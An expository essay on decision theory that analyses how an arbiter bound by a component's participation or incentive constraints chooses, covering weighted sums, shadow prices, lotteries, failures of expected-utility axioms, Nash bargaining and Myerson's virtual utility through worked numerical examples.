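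Although b is on the Pareto frontier, the frontier's shape prevents any weighted sum of the two utilities from selecting it. If we plot the component's utility on the horizontal axis and the arbiter's on the vertical axis, the straight line from a to c passes above b. Where the component's utility is 5, the arbiter's utility is 5.83 on the line but only 4 at b. Maximizing a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler in from the top right until it touches one of the points, with the weights setting its tilt. Because b is below the line from a to c, the ruler touches a or c first at every tilt.

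Designers of systems with several objectives often have this problem. They call a point like b "unsupported", and *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) shows that the definitions of "supported" in use are not all equivalent when choices are discrete. *A deterministic optimization algorithm for nonconvex and combinatorial bi-objective programming* (2024) develops another way to find points on the frontier, partly because weighted sums can miss points in its dents and gaps.

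If the composite never faces lotteries, one possible reply is that the component's numbers are partly arbitrary. Only the order of its utilities then matters, so we could just as well score its outcomes 0, 9 and 12. With a weight of 1, the totals become 10, 13 and 12, and b has the highest. The reply fails once someone offers the component a gamble, because the two scores for b imply different choices. With the original score of 5, the component finds b exactly as good as a 5/12 chance of c with a otherwise, whereas with a score of 9 it would take a 3/4 chance of c to match b.

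Gaps in the menu also make the shadow price misleading. Suppose the reservation level is 4. The arbiter still chooses b, which gives the component 5, so the constraint is slack and a slightly higher level would not reduce the arbiter's payoff. On its own, the arbiter would choose a, so a shadow price of zero would wrongly suggest that the composite is acting as the arbiter would alone. As the reservation level rises, the arbiter's payoff drops from 10 to 4 just above 0 and from 4 to 0 just above 5, and no single rate can describe these jumps.

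### What lotteries repair

If the arbiter can randomize, it will choose a with probability 7/12 and c with probability 5/12. The component's expected utility is then 5/12 × 12 = 5, so it accepts. The arbiter's expected utility is 7/12 × 10 ≈ 5.83, compared with 4 from b.

This lottery does maximize a weighted sum. With a weight of 5/6 on the component, a and c each score 10, so any lottery between them also scores 10, while b scores only 8.17. The multiplier, 5/6, is also a shadow price again. If the reservation level rises from 5 to 6, the arbiter has to offer even odds of a and c, and its expected payoff falls by exactly 5/6, to 5.

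As with the pizza contract, the component has to commit before the draw. If it can still leave afterwards, the arbiter goes back to b. Kübler, Yang and colleagues (2025, revised May 2026) build this distinction into their model in *A Lagrangian Approach to Optimal Randomization*. Some of their constraints need to hold only on average over the lottery, while others must hold for every action the lottery might select. They concede that explicit lottery contracts are uncommon, but point out that institutions often use something similar, such as random audits and randomized eligibility rules.

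Lotteries remove the dents, as they did in Critch and Russell's polygon. Guaranteeing that multipliers exist usually also requires Slater's condition, which is that at least one option gives every component strictly more than its reservation level. In *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets*, Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2016) set out the general result that every constrained optimum has multipliers if the problem has no dents and such an option exists. In the running example, option c meets the condition because it gives the component 12, which is above its reservation level.

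Otherwise, a suitable finite weight may not exist. Suppose an arbiter gets x units of utility from singing for x hours. The component loses x² units and would leave rather than hear any singing, so its reservation level is 0. With a weight of λ on the component, the weighted sum is x − λx², which is largest when x is 1/(2λ). Even a weight of 50 allows 36 seconds of singing. However high the weight, the arbiter's gain from a short enough song exceeds the component's weighted loss, so no finite weight produces silence. Silence would require giving the arbiter no weight at all.

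This can't happen when the arbiter chooses among lotteries over a finite list of outcomes. The problem is then linear, and Boyd and Vandenberghe note that linear constraints don't have to hold with strict inequality. For instance, if the reservation level in the running example is 12, only c is acceptable and nothing gives the component more than 12. Any weight of 5/6 or above still makes c a best choice.

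As that example shows, more than one weight may fit. Suppose we add an outcome d to the menu, worth 9 to the arbiter and 6 to the component, and set the reservation level at 6. The arbiter then chooses d for certain. This is the best choice for any weight on the component between 1/6 and 3/2, so an outsider who saw only that choice could not tell whether the component counts for much less than the arbiter or for considerably more. The shadow price now depends on the direction of the change. Raising the reservation level by one unit leaves the arbiter 3/2 worse off, while lowering it by one unit leaves the arbiter 1/6 better off. *The envelope theorem, Euler and Bellman equations, without differentiability* (Marimon and Werner, 2021) proves a general version of this result, in which the range of possible multipliers determines the rates of change on either side.

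### Finding the lottery by adjusting the price

Kübler and colleagues prove that an optimal lottery, such as the one here with probabilities 7/12 and 5/12, gives positive probability only to options that maximize the Lagrangian at the right multipliers. The reasoning is the same as for a player who randomizes in a game. If one option in the lottery had a lower Lagrangian value than another, moving its probability to the better one would raise the average. This is why b never appears in the lottery, although the component would accept it.

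They also prove that the multipliers can be found without considering lotteries. For a given λ, the Lagrangian in the example is 10 − 5λ for a, 4 for b and 7λ for c. As λ increases from zero, the largest of these values falls until c overtakes a, then rises. It is lowest at the multiplier, λ = 5/6, where it equals what the arbiter gets from the best lottery, 5.83.

Their algorithm finds this point by trial and error. It starts with a guess at the multipliers and picks the single option with the largest Lagrangian. It then raises the multiplier of each constraint that the option violates and lowers the multiplier of each constraint that the option satisfies with room to spare. It repeats these steps with smaller and smaller adjustments.

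In the example, when λ is below 5/6, the algorithm picks a, which leaves the component 5 units short and raises λ in proportion to 5. When λ is above 5/6, it picks c, which gives the component 7 units too many and lowers λ in proportion to 7. For λ to stay close to 5/6, the rises have to balance the falls, which takes seven choices of a for every five of c. The frequencies of the algorithm's choices therefore approach the probabilities in the best lottery, even though it never picks a lottery itself.

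Kübler and colleagues tried this on a textbook problem in which an employer cannot observe a worker's effort, so there are both incentive constraints and a participation constraint. The recommended effort kept switching between 0.050 and 1.075, on a scale from 0.05 to 1.95. The algorithm chose the higher effort when the multiplier on the participation constraint was low, with pay of about 0.55 or 1.40 depending on output, and the lower effort when the multiplier was high, with a fixed wage of 1.20. Over the last 250 or so of 4,000 rounds, the lower effort had a frequency of 0.0917, allowing for the size of the adjustments, compared with a probability of 0.0924 under linear programming, the standard method. The new algorithm took 0.05 seconds and linear programming took 1.69 seconds.

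The algorithm is a way to calculate a lottery, and real arbiters need not work like this. But an arbiter could, if it made the same decision many times and the component cared only about its average result. The composite would then serve the arbiter on most days and the component on the rest. Each choice would maximize a weighted sum, with weights that keep crossing 5/6. The composite would seem indecisive to an outsider, even though the switching would be part of a single consistent plan.

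### When the weights fit but do not decide

At a weight of 5/6, the arbiter's preferred lottery scores 10. Choosing a for certain and choosing c for certain also score 10, although the component would reject the first and the second leaves the arbiter with nothing. Maximizing the weighted sum therefore rules out b but doesn't determine how often the composite should choose a.

Cole and Kubler give an even simpler case. An arbiter must make two payments, each between 0 and 1, that add up to at least 1, and it wants to pay as little as possible. It should therefore pay exactly 1 in total. The multiplier on the constraint is 1, because raising the required total by a small amount costs the arbiter that amount. But if the constraint is replaced by a charge of 1 for every unit of shortfall and a credit of 1 for every unit of excess, the arbiter is indifferent between all possible totals. Paying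 0, which breaks the constraint, and paying 2, which is wasteful, both score as well as paying 1.

In *On the Recursive Saddle Point Method* (2004), Messner and Pavoni found this fault in a popular technique for long-term contracts, which uses weights to track what the parties owe each other. In their example, a principal divides a steady income with an agent, and each party's utility is the amount it gets. Whatever one gains the other loses, so the frontier is a straight line with a slope of −1. With equal weights, every point on the line maximizes the weighted sum of utilities. With unequal weights, as Marimon and Werner observe of a similar example, the party with the larger weight gets everything. So no weights single out a division such as 70 to 30.

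In the logarithmic pie case, the weight determines the split because the frontier is curved everywhere. A weight of λ gives the component a share of λ/(1 + λ), so a weight of 1/4 gives it a fifth and a weight of 2 gives it two-thirds. In the money case, weights of 1 determine the outcome, c, but not the payment, which depends on the reservation level. The weighted sum is 12 whether the arbiter charges 7 or nothing.

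Golosov and colleagues state that if only one option maximizes the Lagrangian at the right multipliers, it solves the constrained problem, but if several do, some of them may not. Several options can tie in this way when the frontier has flat sections, which are common. Marimon and Werner list linear preferences among the causes, along with the lotteries that economists introduce to fill in dents in the frontier. So the lotteries that guarantee that a composite's choice maximizes some weighted sum of utilities often also ensure that many other choices maximize the same sum.

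Cole and Kubler find the two ends of the flat stretch, one best for the principal and the other best for the agent, and randomize between them so that the agent gets exactly what the contract owes it. In the running example the ends are a and c, and the odds of a to c are 7 to 5 because the reservation level is 5. The odds would be even at a level of 6 and 1 to 3 at a level of 9, but the weight would still be 5/6. Someone who knew both parties' utilities and the exact weight would therefore also need to know what the component could get elsewhere to predict how often the composite chooses a.

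## Which expected-utility axioms the composite satisfies

The four axioms concern whether choices among different lotteries are consistent with one another, but a multiplier describes only one choice from one menu. A composite can therefore maximize some weighted sum on every occasion and still have no utility function. Whether it has one depends largely on what the component can refuse and when. We assume for now that the parties know everything about one another and that each choice stands alone.

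### When the component judges the lottery as a whole

Suppose the component's reservation level stays at 5, and the component accepts or refuses a lottery before the draw, based on the lottery's expected utility to it. The menu may include lotteries as well as sure outcomes. If the arbiter can also randomize, this adds options to the menu but doesn't change how the composite ranks them.

Lotteries that give the component at least 5 are acceptable, and they all rank above lotteries that give it less. Among acceptable lotteries, those with higher expected utility for the arbiter rank higher. Unacceptable lotteries all tie at the bottom, because the component leaves if the arbiter proposes any of them.

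This ranking is complete and transitive, although ranking the lowest options is only a convention, since the composite never really chooses among them. The same ranking applies to every menu, so removing an option that the composite didn't choose never changes its choice, provided that the arbiter always breaks ties in the same way.

The composite violates independence, however. It ranks b above a because the component would refuse a. A fair coin flip between a and c gives the arbiter an expected utility of 5 and the component 6, while one between b and c gives them 2 and 8.5. The component would accept either lottery, so the arbiter chooses the one between a and c, which reverses the composite's ranking of a and b.

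Mixing can also make an acceptable option unacceptable. The composite ranks b above c, but an even lottery between b and a gives the component only 2.5, while an even lottery between c and a gives it 6, so the composite chooses the lottery with c.

Both examples involve a, which the component would refuse on its own, and the violations appear only when such an option is available. When the component would accept every lottery involved, it would also accept any mixture of them, so the arbiter's expected utility decides among them and independence holds. An observer who saw the composite choose only among acceptable lotteries would therefore see it maximize the expected value of the arbiter's utility function.

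The failure also appears in the multipliers. Here is what the composite chooses when the arbiter can mix two of the outcomes in any proportion, and the weights on the component's utility that would fit the choice.

| Outcomes available | Choice | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | b | 1.2 or more |
| b and c | b | 4/7 or less |
| a and c | a with probability 7/12, otherwise c | exactly 5/6 |

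Each choice is consistent with some weight, but no two are consistent with the same weight. A composite with a fixed weight would satisfy independence, because a weighted sum of expected utilities is itself an expected utility. In the last row, the composite also strictly prefers a lottery to each of its two possible outcomes, which no expected-utility maximizer does.

The composite also violates continuity. It ranks b above c and c above a, so continuity requires some lottery over b and a to be exactly as good as c. But b gives the component exactly 5, and any chance of a brings that below 5. The component therefore refuses every such lottery, and they all rank below c. Continuity would fail even if b gave the component 5.5. The component would then accept up to a one-in-eleven chance of a. Raising the chance to that limit would make the lottery better for the arbiter, so it would stay above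 c. Any higher chance would drop the lottery to the bottom of the ranking, so no lottery would be exactly as good as c.

People disagree about whether rationality requires continuity. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that this assumption is central to the dispute between Harsanyi and John Rawls, who thought that a just society should put the position of its worst-off members first. A participation constraint resembles a guaranteed minimum of this sort, since no gain to the arbiter makes up for a shortfall to the component. But the arbiter respects this minimum only because the component can leave.

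### When the component can refuse each outcome

Now suppose the component can still leave after the draw. It stays if the result is b or c and leaves if the result is a, and the arbiter gets −2 if it leaves. The arbiter therefore values a at −2 rather than 10 in any lottery that includes it.

This composite has a utility function that assigns 4 to b, 0 to c and −2 to a. The composite ranks every lottery by the expected value of these numbers, so it satisfies all four axioms. For example, continuity requires some lottery over a and b to be exactly as good as c, and a one-third chance of b with a otherwise meets that requirement. Half a and half c is worth −1, so a no longer gains an advantage over b when mixed with c.

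This function matches the arbiter's own on the acceptable outcomes. The component determines which outcomes can happen but not how the composite ranks them. Allowing the arbiter to randomize makes no difference, because a lottery's value is an average of its outcomes' values and can't exceed the best of them.

If the component refuses in advance any lottery that could result in a, the composite is still an ordinary expected-utility maximizer over lotteries on b and c. But it now treats a as if it were infinitely bad, so continuity fails once lotteries involving a are included.

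The drawback of this coherence is that the composite chooses b even though both parties would prefer a lottery with equal chances of a and c. Mongin and Pivato distinguish between respecting unanimous preferences before uncertainty resolves and respecting them afterwards. The composite never picks an outcome when both parties prefer another that the component would accept, but it sometimes rejects lotteries that both prefer. If the component commits before the draw, the composite chooses the lottery but violates independence.

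The composite can't satisfy all the expected-utility axioms and also guarantee the component 5 on every menu. By Harsanyi's theorem, it would need fixed weights to do both, and no fixed weight on the component is high enough to provide the guarantee. For instance, b gives the component 5 and the arbiter 4, while one lottery over a and c gives the component 4.99 and the arbiter about 5.84. To rule out this lottery, the component's weight would have to be at least 184 times the arbiter's, and lotteries that bring the component even closer to 5 would require higher weights.

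### When the menu moves the reservation level

Whether a component accepts an option may depend on what else the arbiter could have offered. A worker who would take a modest raise from a struggling firm may refuse the same raise from a firm that could easily pay more. Suppose a component insists on at least 40% of the largest gain over no deal that the menu offers it. The arbiter can't randomize, and there are three new options.

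| Option | Arbiter's utility | Component's utility |
|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 2 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 0 | 10 |

If the menu is {x, y}, the component's best payoff is 4, so it insists on at least 1.6. It accepts x, which the arbiter likes best, so the arbiter chooses x. If the menu is {x, y, z}, the component's best payoff is 10, so it insists on at least 4. It now refuses x, and the arbiter settles for y. Adding z switches the choice from x to y even though the composite doesn't choose z. No ranking fits both choices, because it would have to place x above y and also y above x.

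The composite's pairwise choices form a cycle. It chooses x from {x, y} and y from {y, z}, but z from {x, z}, because the component insists on 4 and x gives it only 2.

The composite also violates independence. It chooses z over x, so it should also choose an even lottery between z and y over an even lottery between x and y. The lottery with x gives the arbiter 4 and the component 3, while the lottery with z gives them 1.5 and 7. The component insists on at least 40% of the 7 it could get, or 2.8. The lottery with x meets this demand, so the arbiter chooses it.

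Allowing the arbiter to randomize doesn't help. With all three options available, its best acceptable lottery is x with probability 3/4 and z otherwise, which gives the arbiter 3.75 and the component exactly 4. But if the menu contained only this lottery, x and mixtures of the two, the component's best payoff would be 4 and it would insist on only 1.6. The arbiter would then choose x, which it couldn't choose from the larger menu.

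Lim (2019) describes the same combination of failures in individuals whose tastes depend on a reference point, such as what they expected to get. Even if such people maximize expected utility at each reference point, they violate independence and the weak axiom of revealed preference when the reference point changes. The composite's reference point is the component's best available payoff, and the composite can violate both axioms without any change in either party's tastes.

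An observer who recorded the component's best payoff along with each choice could still predict what the composite would do. As long as z stays on the menu, the component insists on 4, and removing x from {x, y, z} leaves the choice at y.

Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, develops a similar idea for two roommates who are agreeing on household rules. If they fail to agree, they still have to live together, but nothing specifies how. Vartiainen's solution therefore picks two outcomes from the menu, a compromise and a reference outcome that the roommates can treat as the result of disagreement. The consistency condition requires both choices to stay the same if a smaller menu still contains them. If the smaller menu lacks the reference outcome, the compromise may change.

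Only one rule satisfies this condition together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence from the scale of each person's utilities. It chooses the reference outcome and the compromise to maximize the product of the roommates' gains from the first to the second. Without the consistency condition, other rules qualify, including one that depends on the best and worst each roommate could get on the menu. The 40% rule similarly depends on the best payoff its component could get.

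### When a group's choices maximize a function

Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, show how to tell whether any function fits an arrangement's choices across menus. Their result covers rules that pick exactly one point from each menu, where a point lists the payoff to every party. The menus are convex, meaning that every mixture of two available points is also available. This is a natural assumption when the parties can randomize.

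Suppose the rule is Pareto optimal and continuous, so that a small change in the menu makes only a small change in the choice. With two parties, the rule maximizes some function of their payoffs if and only if it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three or more, it needs to satisfy a stricter condition, the strong axiom of revealed preference, which rules out any cycle of choices, however long, in which the group prefers each point to the next.

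Peters and Wakker show what can go wrong with three parties by constructing a rule that gives each party more than 1 whenever the menu allows it. In that case, the rule maximizes the product of the amounts above 1. If the menu can't give everyone at least 1, the rule maximizes the product of the payoffs. If everyone can get at least 1, but only when a particular party gets exactly 1, the rule favours one of the others: party 3 if party 1 is limited to 1, party 1 if party 2 is, and party 2 if party 3 is.

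Suppose the group chooses between pairs of the points (2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1). Between (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), party 2 gets 1 either way, so the rule favours party 1 and picks (2, 1, 1). Between (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1), party 1 gets 1 either way, and the rule favours party 3 and picks (1, 1, 2). Between (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1), party 3 gets 1 either way, and the rule favours party 2 and picks (1, 2, 1). The group's choices form a cycle of length three.

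The cycle never produces a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives, because a convex menu that contains all three points also contains their average, which gives each party 4/3, and the rule picks that average. If a menu could contain only these three points, any choice from it would contradict one of the rule's choices from pairs.

This rule isn't continuous. Peters and Wakker also give a continuous rule for three parties with the same fault, based on an example that David Gale devised for consumer demand, and its cycle takes nine steps. Checking only for cycles up to a fixed length, such as ten steps, isn't enough, because for any fixed length some rule has only longer cycles. Even with two parties, a rule that isn't continuous can have a cycle of four steps.

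This theorem is unnecessary when the arbiter has a fixed reservation level to meet, since the composite then has an explicit ranking. It is more useful when the parties bargain in a way outsiders don't understand. If a continuous, Pareto optimal arrangement has an arbiter and one component, testing whether unchosen options affect the choice is enough to rule out cycles, but with two components the same test can miss a cycle.

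Where a function exists, it need not be a weighted sum. In Peters and Wakker's setting it can't be, because their function must rank any mixture of two different points above the worse of the two. If two points have the same weighted sum, every mixture of them has that sum too, so a weighted sum would rank the mixture equal to both points.

The best-known function that meets the requirement is the Nash product, which multiplies the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Suppose two parties can share 10 units of utility in any way. The product is largest when each gets 5. Now suppose each unit the first party gives up is worth two to the second, so they can reach any point on the line from (10, 0) to (0, 20). The product is then largest at (5, 10). A weighted sum could select the first point only if the weights were equal, and the second only if the first party's weight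 were twice the other's, so the Nash product explains both choices but no weighted sum with fixed weights does.

Shifting weights are therefore compatible with perfect consistency across menus, but not with independence. The points (9, 1) and (1, 9) each have a product of 9, but a fair coin toss between them gives each party an expected 5, for a product of 25. As with the lottery over a and c, the group prefers the toss to either of its outcomes.

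### Hidden decisions

Independence can also fail without any conflict between parties, if the chooser makes a second decision that observers don't see. Suppose a family has to buy a house before they find out which school will accept their child. Here are the utilities of each combination of house and school.

| School | House near North | House near South |
|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 6 |
| South | 0 | 5 |
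| Boarding | 7 | 7 |

Suppose the family is offered an 80% chance of North and a 20% chance of South. They would buy a house near North, for an expected value of 8, and they prefer this gamble to a certain place at the boarding school, which is worth 7. Now suppose a fair coin toss may send the child to South whichever option the family chooses. The gamble becomes a 40% chance of North and a 60% chance of South, and the family would do better to buy near South, for an expected value of 5.4. The boarding option becomes an even chance of boarding or South, which is worth 6 with a house near South, so the family now prefers it.

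The family maximizes the expected value of an ordinary utility function over combinations of schools and houses, but someone who saw only its choices of school would conclude that it violates independence. If the family could wait to buy a house until it knew the school, its choices of school would satisfy independence.

The two-school version of this example comes from *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty* (Ergin and Sarver, 2015). Economists call the family's preferences among school lotteries induced preferences because they result from the hidden decision. *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and induced preferences* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) used such a hidden decision to explain why someone might want to learn a result early even when the news doesn't change what they visibly do. *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (Machina, 1984) considered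 a slightly more general case. Ergin and Sarver go further and prove that, under their axioms, anyone who prefers early news behaves as if they were taking a hidden action between two stages of uncertainty.

A composite can make many decisions that an observer doesn't see. For example, a firm may hire staff before it knows whether it has won a contract, and an observer who sees only its bids may think its preferences among contracts are incoherent. An apparent failure of independence is therefore weak evidence that a composite has conflicting parts.

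A composite that strictly prefers a coin toss to both of the toss's outcomes fails in a more informative way, because a hidden decision by a single expected-utility maximizer can't explain that preference. Suppose a family must choose a house before a school lottery is drawn. It may like the lottery less than the average of the possible results, since no single house suits every school, but it will never like the lottery more than the best of those results. A participation constraint can explain the composite's preference, because a component may accept the lottery but refuse one of its outcomes.

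### Is failing independence a defect?

The usual defence of independence is that a rational chooser should ignore whatever its choice can't affect. Suppose the composite must choose between a and b, but will get c instead if a coin lands tails. Its choice affects the result only if the coin lands heads, and it ranks b above a. Choosing b therefore seems at least as good however the coin lands.

This reasoning fails because the component's response to a on heads depends on what it gets on tails. The component refuses a by itself but accepts a 50% chance of a because the other half brings it c, which is worth 12 to it. The composite therefore can't ignore the tails outcome. The reasoning would be sound if the component could reconsider after the toss, and a composite with that rule does satisfy independence.

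A more elaborate defence of independence looks at sequences of choices. Etchart (2002) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to static situations, in which the chooser makes every decision before any uncertainty resolves. An argument about sequences therefore needs extra assumptions about how people carry out their plans. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), the argument is that people who violate independence will fail to follow through on their plans and can end up trading against themselves. Machina replies that this assumes people ignore what might have happened earlier but didn't, which is what those who reject independence deny.

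*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends the axiom against another common objection, that it rules out preferences that seem rational, such as those in Allais's example. Whether sequences of trades harm composites depends on whether the parties can bind themselves in advance. But in one-off choices, both parties do better under the composite that violates independence than under the one that satisfies it, which leaves them with b, so it is hard to see the violation as a defect from their point of view.

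Independence also conflicts with a common idea of fairness. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond argued against Harsanyi with an example in which someone has to decide which of two people gets a good they can't share. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) uses a version with a kidney and two patients who have equal claims to it. Giving the kidney to either patient would be equally good, so independence implies that tossing a coin would be equally good too. Yet many people think the coin toss is better, because the patient who loses at least had a chance.

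One reply, which Bradley and Stefánsson associate with John Broome, is that getting the kidney after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it without one. If the fair outcome is better, preferring the toss no longer violates independence. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that outcomes need careful description, but point out that this doesn't settle how to redescribe them or whether anyone can do so without contradiction.

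They prefer to treat chances as things that people and planners can value for their own sake. A planner who cares about equality may then want to share the chances equally when the kidney can't be shared. In a more popular alternative to expected utility, the weight on an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. They find that this alternative can explain the preference for a toss only under special and rather arbitrary assumptions.

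An arbiter can choose as Diamond's planner does without caring about fairness. Suppose a clinic needs both patients to stay in its programme, and each will leave unless they have at least a 40% chance of getting the kidney. The clinic doesn't mind who gets it, but giving it to either patient outright would drive the other away, so the clinic tosses a coin. If one patient's alternatives got worse, so that they would stay for a 10% chance, a fair planner would still toss a fair coin, but a clinic that slightly favoured the other patient would give the other patient a 90% chance.

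Some people argue that rational groups, and perhaps individuals, should reject independence for the sake of fairness. Their example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of getting a job offer in California, which would suit him even better than Boston and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. If he gets the offer, they will move there. The utilities below are one set that fits these preferences.

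| City | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 2 |
| Boston | 2 | 5 |
| California | 2 | 10 |

Suppose the couple maximizes the product of their expected utilities. If California weren't a possibility, they would choose Boston, which has a product of 10, over Atlanta, which has a product of 8. With a possible job offer in California, they need a fallback in case it doesn't come. If the fallback is Boston, Alice expects 2 and Bob expects 9, for a product of 18. If it is Atlanta, they expect 2.4 and 8.4, for a product of about 20. They therefore choose Atlanta, which violates independence. They switch because Bob already has a large chance of getting what he wants, so it seems fair that Alice should get her way if the offer doesn't come.

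If the offer falls through, Bob may wish they could go to Boston after all. The couple's defenders say the two won't pay to switch, because they still count the good chance Bob had. This requires them to keep to the plan even though Bob never got his reward from it. Some critics would redescribe the outcomes here too, because breaking the agreement would upset Alice.

A stronger objection is that the example depends on the couple having no good way to compensate each other. If Bob could transfer utility to Alice at a fixed rate, they could choose Boston as the fallback, and he could cover her loss out of his gain. They would then maximize a sum of their utilities, as an arbiter does when everyone has enough cash, and independence would hold. The defenders accept this, but point out that most couples can't use side payments to settle a decision as large as where to live.

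Other critics say that a couple's decision rule isn't a preference, and they cite Harsanyi's theorem to argue that only a weighted sum of the spouses' utilities would be one. This dispute is partly about words, and the theorem can't settle it because the theorem assumes that the group satisfies independence. Defenders ask why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't, since Bob also has competing desires and may want to be fair to each desire.

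## Hidden information and utilities that belong to nobody

So far the arbiter has known what each component wants and has been able to see what it does. If either is hidden, the arbiter also faces incentive constraints, which have their own multipliers. These multipliers don't act as Pareto weights, and the function the composite maximizes can include losses that none of the parties incurs.

### Bargaining without bluffs

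The revelation principle lets us consider only rules that make honesty each party's best strategy, and this is enough to cover bargaining in which people bluff. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, show why with a game first studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson. A seller and a buyer each name a price. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise the seller keeps the object. Each knows what the object is worth to them and thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

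In one equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for (2/3)s + 1/4, and a buyer with value b offers (2/3)b + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.9 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.45, the buyer offers 0.68, and they trade at about 0.57.

Now suppose they tell a broker their true values, and the broker does this bluffing for them. They then trade if b exceeds s by at least 1/4, at a price of (s + b + 1/2)/3. Neither has a reason to lie.

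The same idea works when the parties also take actions that nobody can monitor. In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) describes a mediator that works out what lies the parties would have told under the original scheme and how they would have disobeyed its instructions, then privately recommends the actions they would have ended up taking.

### A price on a difference

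The multiplier on a participation constraint can act as a Pareto weight because the reservation level is a fixed number and drops out of the Lagrangian. An incentive constraint instead compares what the component gets by being honest and obedient with what it would get by lying or disobeying. Both payoffs depend on the arbiter's rule, so neither drops out, and the multiplier applies to the difference between them. The arbiter can meet the constraint by making honesty more rewarding or by making lying less rewarding, though the latter may benefit nobody.

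Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, collects these terms into a "virtual utility" for each party. When the parties have no private information and the only problem is getting them to obey, the formula is

v_i(d) = λ_i u_i(d) + Σ_e β_i(e | d_i) × [u_i(d) − u_i(e, d_−i)].

Here d is a list of everybody's actions, and d_i is party i's action. The first term is the party's real utility multiplied by its Pareto weight, as before. The list (e, d_−i) is d with party i's action replaced by e. The bracket is what party i gains by obeying rather than switching to e, and it is negative if switching would be better. The multiplier β_i(e | d_i) belongs to the constraint that party i must not expect to gain by doing e when told to do d_i. It is never negative, and it is zero unless the party is indifferent between obeying and switching. The sum runs over all the actions that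 party i could switch to.

With the right multipliers, a plan that meets all the obedience constraints gives positive probability only to outcomes with the highest total virtual utility. Similarly, in the earlier result about lotteries, every option the arbiter might draw has the highest Lagrangian value. Such a plan is "incentive efficient", which *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) defines as maximizing some weighted sum of the parties' expected payoffs subject to their incentive constraints.

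### Two drivers and a mediator

Myerson applies the formula to a game with two players and two actions each. We can picture the players as two drivers who arrive at opposite ends of a narrow bridge, and each can push on or give way.

| Outcome | First driver | Second driver | Real total | Virtual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pushes on, second gives way | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6.67 |
| Both give way | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6.67 |
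| First gives way, second pushes on | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6.67 |
| Both push on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both drivers would like to agree that they will both give way, but a driver who expects the other to give way does better to push on. If each privately tosses a coin to decide whether to give way, neither can gain by doing anything else, and each has an expected payoff of 2.5. Their expected payoffs rise to 3 each if they instead toss one coin that both can see and let it decide who gives way.

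A mediator can do better by telling each driver less. It picks one of the first three outcomes with equal probability and tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to push on knows that the other will give way, and so prefers to obey. A driver told to give way thinks the other is equally likely to push on or give way. Obeying and pushing on are then both worth 2.5, since (4 + 1)/2 = (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so the driver has no reason to disobey. Each driver's expected payoff is 3.33.

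The mediator can't raise the chance that both drivers give way above a third. A driver told to give way gains 1 by disobeying if the other gives way and loses 1 if the other pushes on, so the driver obeys only if the other is at least as likely to push on as to give way. This holds for both drivers, so each of the two one-sided outcomes has to be at least as likely as the outcome in which both give way.

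Here the Pareto weights are both 1, and the multiplier on each driver's temptation to push on when told to give way is 2/3. If both give way, each driver's virtual utility is 4 + (2/3)(4 − 5) = 3.33. If only one gives way, that driver's virtual utility is 1 + (2/3)(1 − 0) = 1.67, and the other's is still 5. The virtual utilities add up to 6.67 in either case, although the real utilities add up to 8 when both give way and 6 when only one does.

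No positive weights on the drivers' real utilities could produce this tie. The first two outcomes tie only if the first driver's weight is three times the second's, and the last two tie only if it is a third of the second's. The composite also breaks the Pareto condition if we judge it by outcomes alone, because both drivers would prefer a certain 4 to the lottery that gives each of them an expected 3.33. An outsider who didn't know the drivers could disobey would wonder why the mediator didn't tell them both to give way.

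### A mediator that profits from a jam

Myerson's mediator wants the drivers to do well. In our extension of his example, the mediator is self-interested. It owns a tow truck and gets a payoff of 1 if both drivers push on and 0 otherwise.

The mediator can't tell both drivers to push on, because each would expect the other to do so and would give way, getting 1 instead of 0. A driver told to push on gains 1 by obeying if the other gives way, getting 5 instead of 4, and loses 1 if the other also pushes on. Both drivers will therefore obey only if a jam is no more likely than either of the outcomes in which just one driver pushes on. These three probabilities add up to at most 1, so the chance of a jam is at most 1/3. The mediator reaches this limit by making the three outcomes equally likely and never telling both drivers to give way. Each driver then expects 2.

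Suppose the drivers have to listen to the mediator. There are then no participation constraints, so neither driver has a Pareto weight. If participation were all that mattered, the composite would act exactly as the arbiter would alone, and there would always be a jam. But the drivers can still disobey, which prevents this. The multiplier on each driver's temptation to give way when told to push on is 1/3, so a jam scores 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Each one-sided outcome also scores 1/3, and the outcome in which both give way scores 0.

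The drivers influence the choice here, but not as parties with Pareto weights would. If each driver also got a bonus of 10 whenever the other gave way, their utilities in those cases would rise from 5 and 4 to 15 and 14. The difference would still be 1, so the mediator's best plan would not change. If either driver had a positive Pareto weight, the bonus would count in favour of outcomes in which the other driver gives way.

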